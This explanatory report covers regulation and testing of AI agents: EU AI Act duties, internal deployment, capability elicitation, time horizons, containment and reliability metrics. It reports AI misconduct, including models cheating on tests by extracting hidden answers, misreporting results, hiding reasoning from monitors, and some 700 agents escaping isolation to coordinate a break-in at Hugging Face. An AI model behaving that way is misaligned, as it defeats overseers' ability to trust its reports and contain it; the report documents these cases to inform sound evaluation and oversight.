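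Software operations get the least attention. A company can let an agent change its servers without asking anyone, as long as its contracts and the general law on security and privacy allow it. Dayos, for example, chose its own three tiers for IT requests. A company could face much heavier duties if an agent with the same skills controlled part of an electricity grid.

In government services, testers may not be able to say what counts as an error. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. The agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single allocation is clearly correct. An error budget can still cover plain mistakes, such as a wrong income figure or a lost application. But test cases can't settle whether the priorities are acceptable, because that is a political question.

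### The EU AI Act's duties

The AI Act puts its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems. These include certain regulated products and their safety components, and systems for use in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit. The retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants would.

A high-risk system needs a risk management process that runs for as long as the system exists. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which gives the amended law, the provider (the organisation that develops the system or puts its name on it) must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". Before release, the provider must test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance to suit the intended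 purpose. The law gives no figures for these thresholds, so they resemble an error budget that the provider sets.

The accuracy duty also sets no specific level. The European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. A deployer can compare the declared figure with the error rate it can accept. But a hiring agent that is 95% accurate could misjudge 500 of 10,000 applicants, and the accuracy figure would not show whether most of those were good candidates it rejected.

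Human oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this last duty for focusing on providers, because the bias also arises from the design and the context of use. An overseer who knows about the bias but has ten seconds for each case will probably still approve too many cases.

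These duties were due to start in August 2026 for many systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The National Law Review gives examples of listed areas, such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and of regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery. Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because of delays in writing the technical standards that companies need in order to comply, and in setting up national authorities.

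The postponement has a lasting effect on systems released in the meantime, because the duties apply to a high-risk agent put on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Developers will probably change an agent's model or tools fairly often, but the amendment leaves room for argument about which of those changes are significant.

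### Whether these rules suit agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act suits systems with a fixed task and stable behaviour, and that agents often have neither. Their first example is an office vending machine run by Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Claude could find suppliers and manage stock, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. A single accuracy figure from Anthropic's offices would have been of very little use to the newspaper.

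They make a similar objection to the oversight duty. A stop button helps if someone can recognise when to press it, but an agent in a new situation may go wrong in ways that nobody has described. Undoing its work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may not be one after the agent has sent an email or made a payment.

Gardhouse and colleagues' most practical criticism is that most of the obligations fall on the provider, even though the deployer chooses the agent's tools and permissions. The provider must design the agent so that people can oversee it and must tell the deployer how to do so. The deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee the agent, but in their reading, these duties don't clearly oblige it to set up complex oversight measures.

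Much of the reply to these criticisms comes from the same paper. The Act requires risk management to continue throughout the system's life and take in data from actual use, rather than relying on one test before release. That data would be the way to learn about the second vending machine. Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, the provider of a general-purpose system also can't avoid the high-risk category by adding a disclaimer to its terms of service if its other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible. And under the Omnibus, a company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then share documents and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use.

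A separate, voluntary code of practice covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The code asks developers to test the model with tools and a scaffold, which comes much nearer to testing an agent as a whole. It also asks them to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

The defenders have the better case on testing, because words like "appropriate" allow standards designed for agents. European standards bodies were still working on the standards for high-risk systems in mid-2026 and expected them by the end of the year. The criticism about deployers is harder to answer, because the retailer, not the company that trained the model, decides whether an employee sees a refund before the money leaves. Better standards for providers won't change that.

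### Agents inside the developer's own company

An AI company usually puts its newest agents to work on its own code and research before anyone outside can use them. This is also a deployment, because the agents take real actions. Some also have access to things that no customer's agent would reach.

The question became urgent in late 2026. More than two dozen sources described internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI to Mills (2026) for the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Many employees reportedly no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which were far ahead of the public ones and had proved difficult to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The companies were also debating whether to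 keep future models for internal use only. The sources were anonymous and Mills gave no test results, so outsiders can't judge how serious the failures were.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic addressed internal use more directly, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

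Anthropic is right that keeping a model unreleased removes only some of the risk. Fewer people can misuse the model, but it can still harm outsiders. Mills attributes the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models. Gardhouse and colleagues add that attackers could hijack a developer's internal agents to steal its models and code. Nobody can recall a stolen model, so a check after the theft would be too late.

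The acceptable error rate can also be surprisingly low. Suppose a developer runs 2,000 agents that each take 500 actions a day, for a total of a million actions. At the rate that suited the retailer, 1 severe error in 300,000 actions, the developer would have about three severe errors a day. Each might involve an agent copying a model to an outside server or tampering with a safety test.

A developer has some advantages in catching these errors, because it can keep complete logs and its staff understand the systems better than most customers would. But according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. If monitors depend on that reasoning, the share of errors they catch could fall just as the agents become able to do more damage. The developer also judges its own tests and benefits most from them, and some employees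 told Mills they feared that executives would put profit before safety. Someone outside the research team should therefore be able to refuse an internal deployment, and the developer should run the tests before the first internal use instead of waiting until just before the public release.

European law covers this stage only partly. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, according to the text in AGORA, a collection of AI laws. It also excludes systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A company's own use of a system can count as putting it into service, so an internal payroll agent might fall under the Act if its purpose was high-risk. An agent that only helps to develop the next model has a much stronger claim to the exemption, though it may be more dangerous than the payroll agent.

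## Testing what the agent can do

After the deployer sets an error budget, testers measure what the agent can do. A good result can support either less oversight or more, depending on what the testers asked the agent to do.

Testers might give the refund agent 300 past complaints. If it pays the right amount to the right card in nearly all of them, the retailer has a reason to let it pay more refunds without approval. In another test, they tell the agent to act for a thief and get as much money as it can out of a simulated payment system. If it finds a way to refund the same parcel twice, the retailer needs stricter limits or closer monitoring. A better model may both handle complaints more accurately and find more ways to steal. The retailer could then let the agent handle larger refunds alone while tightening the controls in the payment software.

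If testers underrate the agent's competence, the retailer pays employees to approve refunds that didn't need approval. If they underrate its ability to steal, the retailer releases it with too few safeguards. Testers should therefore measure competence on the exact version the retailer will release, and measure harmful capability on the strongest version they can reasonably build.

### Running a capability test

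The tasks should come from the real work, but a simple random sample can miss rare and costly cases. Suppose 90% of the retailer's complaints concern one broken item, 8% involve several parcels, and 2% are disputes about possible fraud. A random sample of 200 complaints would contain only about four disputes. The testers can instead take 100 complaints of each kind and weight the results by how common each kind is. If the agent handles 99% of the simple cases correctly, 90% of the cases with several parcels and 60% of the disputes:

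overall success = 0.90 × 0.99 + 0.08 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.975

The 97.5% is a fair estimate for the whole workload, but the 60% is more useful because the retailer can act on it by sending every dispute to an employee. Some past decisions may be wrong, so experienced staff should agree on the right outcome of each case before the agent attempts it.

The agent then works on a copy of the order system, with the tools, permissions and instructions it will have after release. The payment company's test mode lets the agent make refunds without moving money. When the agent finishes, the testers check that the system shows exactly one refund, for the right amount and to the right card, and that no unrelated record has changed.

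The agent's report that it paid the customer is weak evidence that it did. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a machine-learning technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The agents achieved at most 15% of the human technique's gains, despite running experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

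A check of the final state can also fail if the agent finds out what the check looks for. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A refund agent could similarly mark an order as refunded without paying anyone, and pass if the testers looked only at the order's status. Testers should compare several records and read some of the logs.

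Testers should also record how much time and money each case takes. Suppose the agent costs $0.40 per complaint and resolves 80% of them, and an employee handles each of the rest for $5. The average cost is $1.40 (0.40 + 0.20 × 5). If an employee must also approve every refund the agent proposes, at $2 each, the average rises to $3 (1.40 + 0.80 × 2). Compared with the $5 cost of having an employee handle each complaint, approval reduces the saving from $3.60 to $2.

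### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out an agent's full capability. Part of this work is fixing simple problems. An agent may fail because it formats tool requests wrongly or runs out of budget, and a small change to the scaffold can fix this. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its testers choose a scaffold and fix such problems on a small set of development tasks, then run the agent six times on each task in a larger, separate set. Tuning the scaffold on the tasks used for the final score would probably make the score too high.

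Budgets are easy to get wrong. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested GPT-6 Astra by having it run a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra gave these models too few tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

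Better scaffolding can also make it hard to tell how much the model itself has improved. In the Remote Labor Index, agents attempt real freelance projects, and human evaluators judge whether the work is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but the newer models tested also had stronger scaffolds. This hardly matters to a company choosing an agent, because it will use the model and scaffold together.

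A weak attempt misleads testers most when they are looking for harmful capability. If the model refuses to attack a test server, they learn that it was unwilling but not whether it could have succeeded. A criminal might get past the refusal, supply better tools or spend far more on the attempt. OpenAI gave METR the final GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version that, judging by the name, had fewer safeguards, and access to the model's raw reasoning.

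An attacker may also need only one success. If an agent succeeds at a harmful task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, if the attempts are independent. A 5% success rate would make the agent useless for processing refunds, but it could be good enough for a thief who can keep trying.

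Testers can't know that they have found an agent's full capability. They can keep improving the scaffold until further work stops raising the score, and report how many people and how much time and computing power they used. If an agent fails after one afternoon with a standard scaffold, that is much weaker evidence that it lacks the capability than if it fails after a month of specialist work. Even then, someone may build a better scaffold after release.

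### Task time horizons

METR's time horizon is a widely used measure of how capable agents are. It is the length of task that METR predicts an agent will complete with a given probability, where length is the time a human expert needs. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent itself may take much less time than the expert, or more.

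To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages their successful times, using the geometric mean. It then fits a logistic curve to the agent's results, so that the predicted chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the agent's chance of success falls as *t* increases. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

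OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread that cites METR's report. These two points imply a *b* of about 0.8. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The half-minute figure is therefore only an illustration, but it shows that a 50% horizon can be a poor guide to work that has to be right nearly every time.

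Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80% horizon as more useful than the 50% one for deciding how much work to give an agent without review. Even an 80% success rate would be far too low for the refund agent, because it would get one case in five wrong.

Horizons have since grown quickly. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons still held, a 40-hour horizon at 50% would mean about 7 hours at 80%, but that ratio may well have changed.

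The longest horizons are also the hardest to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its expanded task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of the tasks. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. The November update added tasks that should take people far longer. Even shorter horizons were quite uncertain. Metavert gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. But when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, the results mostly stayed within the earlier intervals.

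Cheating can affect a test's result more than the choice of tasks does. When METR began measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, it found that the estimate depended heavily on which attempts it detected as cheating and how it treated them.

METR states several other limits. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who already knows the project. So a retailer can't conclude that an agent with a horizon of several hours will handle a complaint that takes a clerk five minutes. The clerk may know things about the shop's customers that nobody has written down.

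The horizon also doesn't show which tasks will fail. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a deployer can tell in advance which tasks the agent will always fail, it can give them to people. The tasks with mixed results need some form of checking, because one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

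The November update also tested models on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent's long time horizon on coding tasks is therefore weak grounds for letting it choose a research direction on its own.

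### Capability thresholds

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, test for dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger specified safeguards. For example, a threshold might be the ability to help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. The developer tests the model under strong elicitation, compares the results with the threshold, and must have any required safeguards in place before going further.

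The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two capability thresholds for each kind of danger it tracked. Models that reached "High" capability needed sufficient safeguards before release, and those that reached "Critical" also needed them during development. Developers revise these frameworks, so the current thresholds may differ.

Sometimes tests can't show which side of a threshold a model is on, which makes the decision hard. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, although it had not confirmed this. This is a sensible way to treat doubt about severe harm, because if a developer waited for proof that the model was dangerous, a weak test would delay the safeguards.

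One possible safeguard is to restrict who can use the model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this by releasing the same model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5, but only a few vetted users can use Claude Mythos 5. The model could find the kind of unknown security flaws that governments use in cyberattacks.

Developers also watch for the ability to automate AI research, because it could speed up the development of more capable models. In its summary of pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this. It based the first judgement mainly on one demanding task and on information from Anthropic, including an interview with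 a researcher. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. Such evidence depends a good deal on expert judgement and the developer's openness.

A company that deploys an agent can set its own thresholds. The retailer might decide that if testers can get the agent to pay out any amount above the refund cap, it will not release the agent until someone fixes the payment software. A good score on ordinary refunds should not offset that result.

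### What averages hide

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents doing the company's own research work succeeded without human help between August and mid-October. The estimates were 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing code that runs models and serves them to users. An agent that split its tasks evenly between the two would average 52%, which is far from its success rate on either. The company could reasonably let the agent monitor many runs and have a person review all its serving code. But even a 21% failure rate may be too high if a missed problem wastes a week of expensive computing.

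The results also varied with the length of the task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase does not measure improvement in capability alone. If researchers learned to keep for themselves the tasks that agents usually fail, the success rate would rise even with the same agent. If they gave agents more ambitious tasks, the increase would understate the improvement. A retailer that lets employees choose which complaints go to its agent would have the same difficulty interpreting the agent's success rate.

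Epoch AI tested agents on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong and colleagues stress that work at this level still fails the task, since Epoch would reject or revise it if a person had submitted it. The criteria the models met may also have been the easier ones. For example, the models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

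Newer models still fell short in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's general capabilities index. A high score on the index is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can do this work unaided. A model can also lead another on the index but trail it in a particular field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put the earlier GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points behind it in software engineering.

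Epoch's test left out some work that agents could already do. Before the October round, Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can already do lowers the average, so the 65% probably understates what the models could do across all of Epoch's work.

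Some schemes combine test results into one score but try to stop a high mark from hiding a low one. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) rates an agent from 0 to 100 on its tested behaviour, its instructions and other context, its compliance with rules, and the organisation's ability to govern it. With equal weights, the score is the fourth root of the four ratings multiplied together. Three ratings of 95 and one of 40 give about 77, compared with 81 for an ordinary average. This is a small penalty for a serious weakness, so the scheme also has "hard blocks" that, for example, keep the score below the level needed for release if the agent has a critical safety failure. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, which makes the tool that calculates the score, but the case for hard blocks does not depend on that product.

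### Limiting the test environment

Tests for harmful capabilities can themselves cause harm. Testers may remove an agent's safeguards, give it powerful tools and reward it for getting past obstacles. If the test environment has a weakness, the agent may reach real systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). InfoQ reports that OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 700 of them found a way to communicate. They coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation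 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI's agents achieved together what none of them could have achieved alone, so testing one agent in isolation could have underestimated the danger. Their contact also makes the evaluation weaker evidence of what one agent can do, because 700 attempts aren't independent measurements if the agents share what they learn.

EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has since strengthened its monitoring and its restrictions on internet access. In November, California sued the company, alleging that its agents had escaped testing environments in at least 80 incidents. If that number is accurate, the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider problem with containment.

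*Securing AI testing environments* (2026), Australian government guidance published the same month, covers tests of AI for cyber capability or for use in cyber defence. It asks organisations to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. They should limit those permissions and use short-lived credentials that staff can revoke. Staff should also practise shutting the test down and isolating the affected systems. The guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, which testers turn off in some of these tests.

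Most of this advice also suits the retailer, although the guidance doesn't cover its refund tests. The testers should give the agent made-up customers and no password that works on the real payment system. Its email tool should deliver only to an internal mailbox, because the agent might ignore an instruction not to write to real customers. The testers should keep the expected answers and the grading software where the agent can't read or change them. They should also cut off the agent's access once during a trial run to confirm that it stops.

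These restrictions make the test less realistic. If the agent can't reach the live internet, testers can't see how it would handle a courier's tracking page that has changed overnight. They can copy the pages it needs and edit the copies between runs, which is safer than opening the connection but will miss some of the surprises of real use.

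## Testing whether the agent performs reliably

A capability test might show that the refund agent can handle a complaint about a broken item. The retailer also needs to know whether the agent would handle the same complaint correctly on another day, when the customer words it badly, or when the order system is slow to respond.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, which they define narrowly, is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this could do.

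Researchers tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that test a general assistant on web browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and an agent passes if it leaves the database in the right state. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Agents ran each task five times unchanged and attempted five reworded versions of it. They were then tested with injected faults and altered data formats.

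The results fill twelve measures, which all run from 0 to 1, with higher scores better. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public scoreboard, gives these ranges for the 15 agents:

| Dimension | Measure | What it captures | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same result on each run | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Action types | Same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Action order | Same sequence of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
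| | Resources | Similar cost and time | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Fault | Copes with failing tools | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | Copes with new data formats | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Copes with rewording | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Confidence matches success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | More confident when right than when wrong | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Both of these together | 0.43–0.84 |
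| Safety | Compliance | Tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | Mildness of the violations | 0.39–0.88 |

The retailer could run a similar test on its 300 past complaints. Running each complaint five times unchanged, five times reworded, once with faults and once with altered formats would take 3,600 runs and cost $1,440 at $0.40 per run.

### Consistency

To measure outcome consistency, testers run a task several times and find *p*, the share of runs that succeed:

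outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent's outcome consistency is the average of its scores over all tasks. If the agent solves a task in four of five runs, the task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. If it solves the task in three of five, the score is 0.04. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, so the measure means little without the success rate. The least accurate agent on the tracker completes 17% of its tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 is higher than that of ten other agents.

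Consistent failures are easier for a deployer to handle than unpredictable ones. Suppose two agents each resolve 60% of a retailer's customer complaints. One always succeeds on the same kinds of complaint, so the retailer can send the rest to employees. The other has a 60% chance of resolving any given complaint, so an employee would have to check all its work.

Testing an erratic agent with only five runs makes it look more consistent than it is. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 for consistency. But five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, and its score would average 0.20.

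A related measure is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of several runs. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding in all of eight runs is about 43% (0.9⁸).

Real failures are often not independent. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran agents twenty times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs. With that same chance on every task, it would almost never have passed a task twenty times in a row (0.665²⁰ is about 0.03%), but it did so on 47.5% of them. The retailer could let such an agent work alone on the tasks it always passes if those tasks share a recognisable feature, although twenty passes can't rule out an error rate of several per cent. Another model, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 57.4% of single runs but passed only 17.6% of tasks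 all twenty times, so the retailer could hand over much less work to it.

The better model can depend on how its work will be checked. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra fully solved 15 tasks in all five runs, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. A team that can verify several attempts and keep the best would prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while a team that needs the first attempt to be right would prefer GPT-6 Astra.

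An agent can also reach the same result by different routes. Suppose it looks up an order, checks the policy and then pays, but on the next run it pays before checking the policy. Both runs contain the same actions, so they score 1 for action types. To score their order, testers count the changes needed to turn one list into the other, divide by the length of the longer list and subtract the result from 1. Here two of the three entries differ, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents generally chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order. If the retailer wants an employee to approve payments, it should therefore attach the approval to the payment tool, because an approval that follows the policy check would come too late whenever the agent pays first.

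Costs and running times varied too, especially on GAIA, so each case needs a spending limit. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Their results may overstate consistency, because they turned off the deliberate randomness in how the models generate text where they could. A deployer should test with the settings it will use.

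### Robustness

All three robustness measures compare the agent's success rate under changed conditions with its normal rate:

robustness = changed success rate / normal success rate, up to a maximum of 1

If the refund agent succeeds on 90% of the original complaints and 81% of the reworded ones, its prompt robustness is 81/90, or 0.90. An agent that succeeds on 30% of both scores 1, so this measure also has to be read alongside accuracy.

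For the fault test, Rabanser and colleagues made 20% of tool calls go wrong, mostly with timeouts, server errors and refusals for sending too many requests. For the environment test, they renamed data fields and changed the format of dates and times. For the prompt test, they used a language model to rewrite the instructions the way people type, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences.

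Most agents scored close to 1 on faults and changed formats, but the fault test seems rather easy. In Rabanser and colleagues' code outline, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would end in an error that the agent had to handle itself. Li and colleagues found much more trouble with tools, with about 80% of failed runs mainly involving tool use, on average across models. Agents did not recover from errors, unmet conditions or unsuccessful searches, and sometimes carried on as if an action had worked. The retailer should therefore test what its agent does when the payment system stays down, and whether it still tells the customer that the money is on its way.

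Rewording caused more trouble than faults or new formats. Most of the leading models still performed well on τ-bench's customer service tasks when requests were reworded, but several did much worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think the narrow choice of actions in τ-bench limits the damage from a misreading, whereas on GAIA a misreading can start the agent on a different web search. Rewording is therefore probably less of a risk for a refund agent with a few fixed tools than for a research assistant. If an agent is sensitive to wording, its deployer can collect the important facts through a form, or have an employee confirm the agent's reading of a request before the agent acts.

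### Predictability

After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. Calibration measures whether that confidence matches the success rate. Testers sort the cases into groups by confidence and compare the two within each group:

calibration = 1 − the sum over groups of (*n* / *N*) × |*a* − *c*|

Here *n* is the number of cases in the group, *N* is the total number of cases, *a* is the group's success rate and *c* is its average stated confidence. Suppose the refund agent handles 100 complaints. It is 95% confident in 60 of them and gets 80% of those right. It is 75% confident in the other 40 and gets 70% of those right. Its calibration is 1 − (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.89.

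Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Testers pair every success with every failure:

discrimination = (pairs where the success has higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

Princeton's *Methodology* explains that chance would give a score of 0.5. A score of 1 means that the agent was more confident in every success than in any failure. If three correct refunds have confidence 90, 80 and 60, and two wrong ones have 70 and 50, there are six ways to pair a correct refund with a wrong one. The correct refund has the higher confidence in five of them, so the score is 0.83.

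An agent can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination. If it is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5. The retailer could use the 70% figure to predict how many refunds will go wrong, but not which ones.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, discarding the least confident answers helped most models no more than discarding answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better than random.

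An agent that discriminates poorly can't be trusted to flag its own doubtful cases. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refunds are wrong and employees have time to check 200. If the agent's discrimination is no better than chance, the 200 refunds with the lowest stated confidence will include about 10 of the wrong ones, as a random sample would. The retailer would do better to choose cases by something it can observe itself, such as the amount or the type of complaint. To route cases by stated confidence, the retailer would also have to ask for it before the agent pays. In the Princeton experiment, the agent stated its confidence after finishing, and answers given earlier could be better or worse.

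The combined predictability score can hide this weakness. It uses the Brier score:

Brier score = 1 − the average of (*c* − *y*)²

Here *c* is the stated confidence as a fraction, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on 80% of tasks and has a Brier score of 0.81, but its discrimination is only 0.54. If it had reported 80% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.84 with no discrimination. A deployer that plans to rely on the agent's reports of low confidence should check discrimination separately.

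### Safety

To measure safety, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model read the log of each run and look for broken rules, such as skipping an identity check or refunding the wrong amount. It rated the severity of each violation, with a weight of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. A task with several violations counts only the worst. The score is:

safety = 1 − *v* × *s*

Here *v* is the share of tasks with a violation and *s* is the average severity of those violations. Using the measures in the table, *v* = 1 − compliance and *s* = 1 − harm.

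An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks and otherwise behaves perfectly gets a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety in the average would raise its overall reliability score from 0.80 to about 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues therefore average only the other three dimensions and treat any worsening in safety as a hard constraint.

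The separate score has a similar problem. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99, because the score weights a catastrophe only four times as heavily as a minor violation. The retailer should therefore count violations at each level of severity and compare each count with the error budget for that level.

Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones. In customer service, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low or moderate in severity. However, for ten of the 15 agents on the tracker, violations averaged medium severity or worse (a harm score of 0.50 or lower). All these figures depend on a language model's judgement, which the team lists as a limitation of the study.

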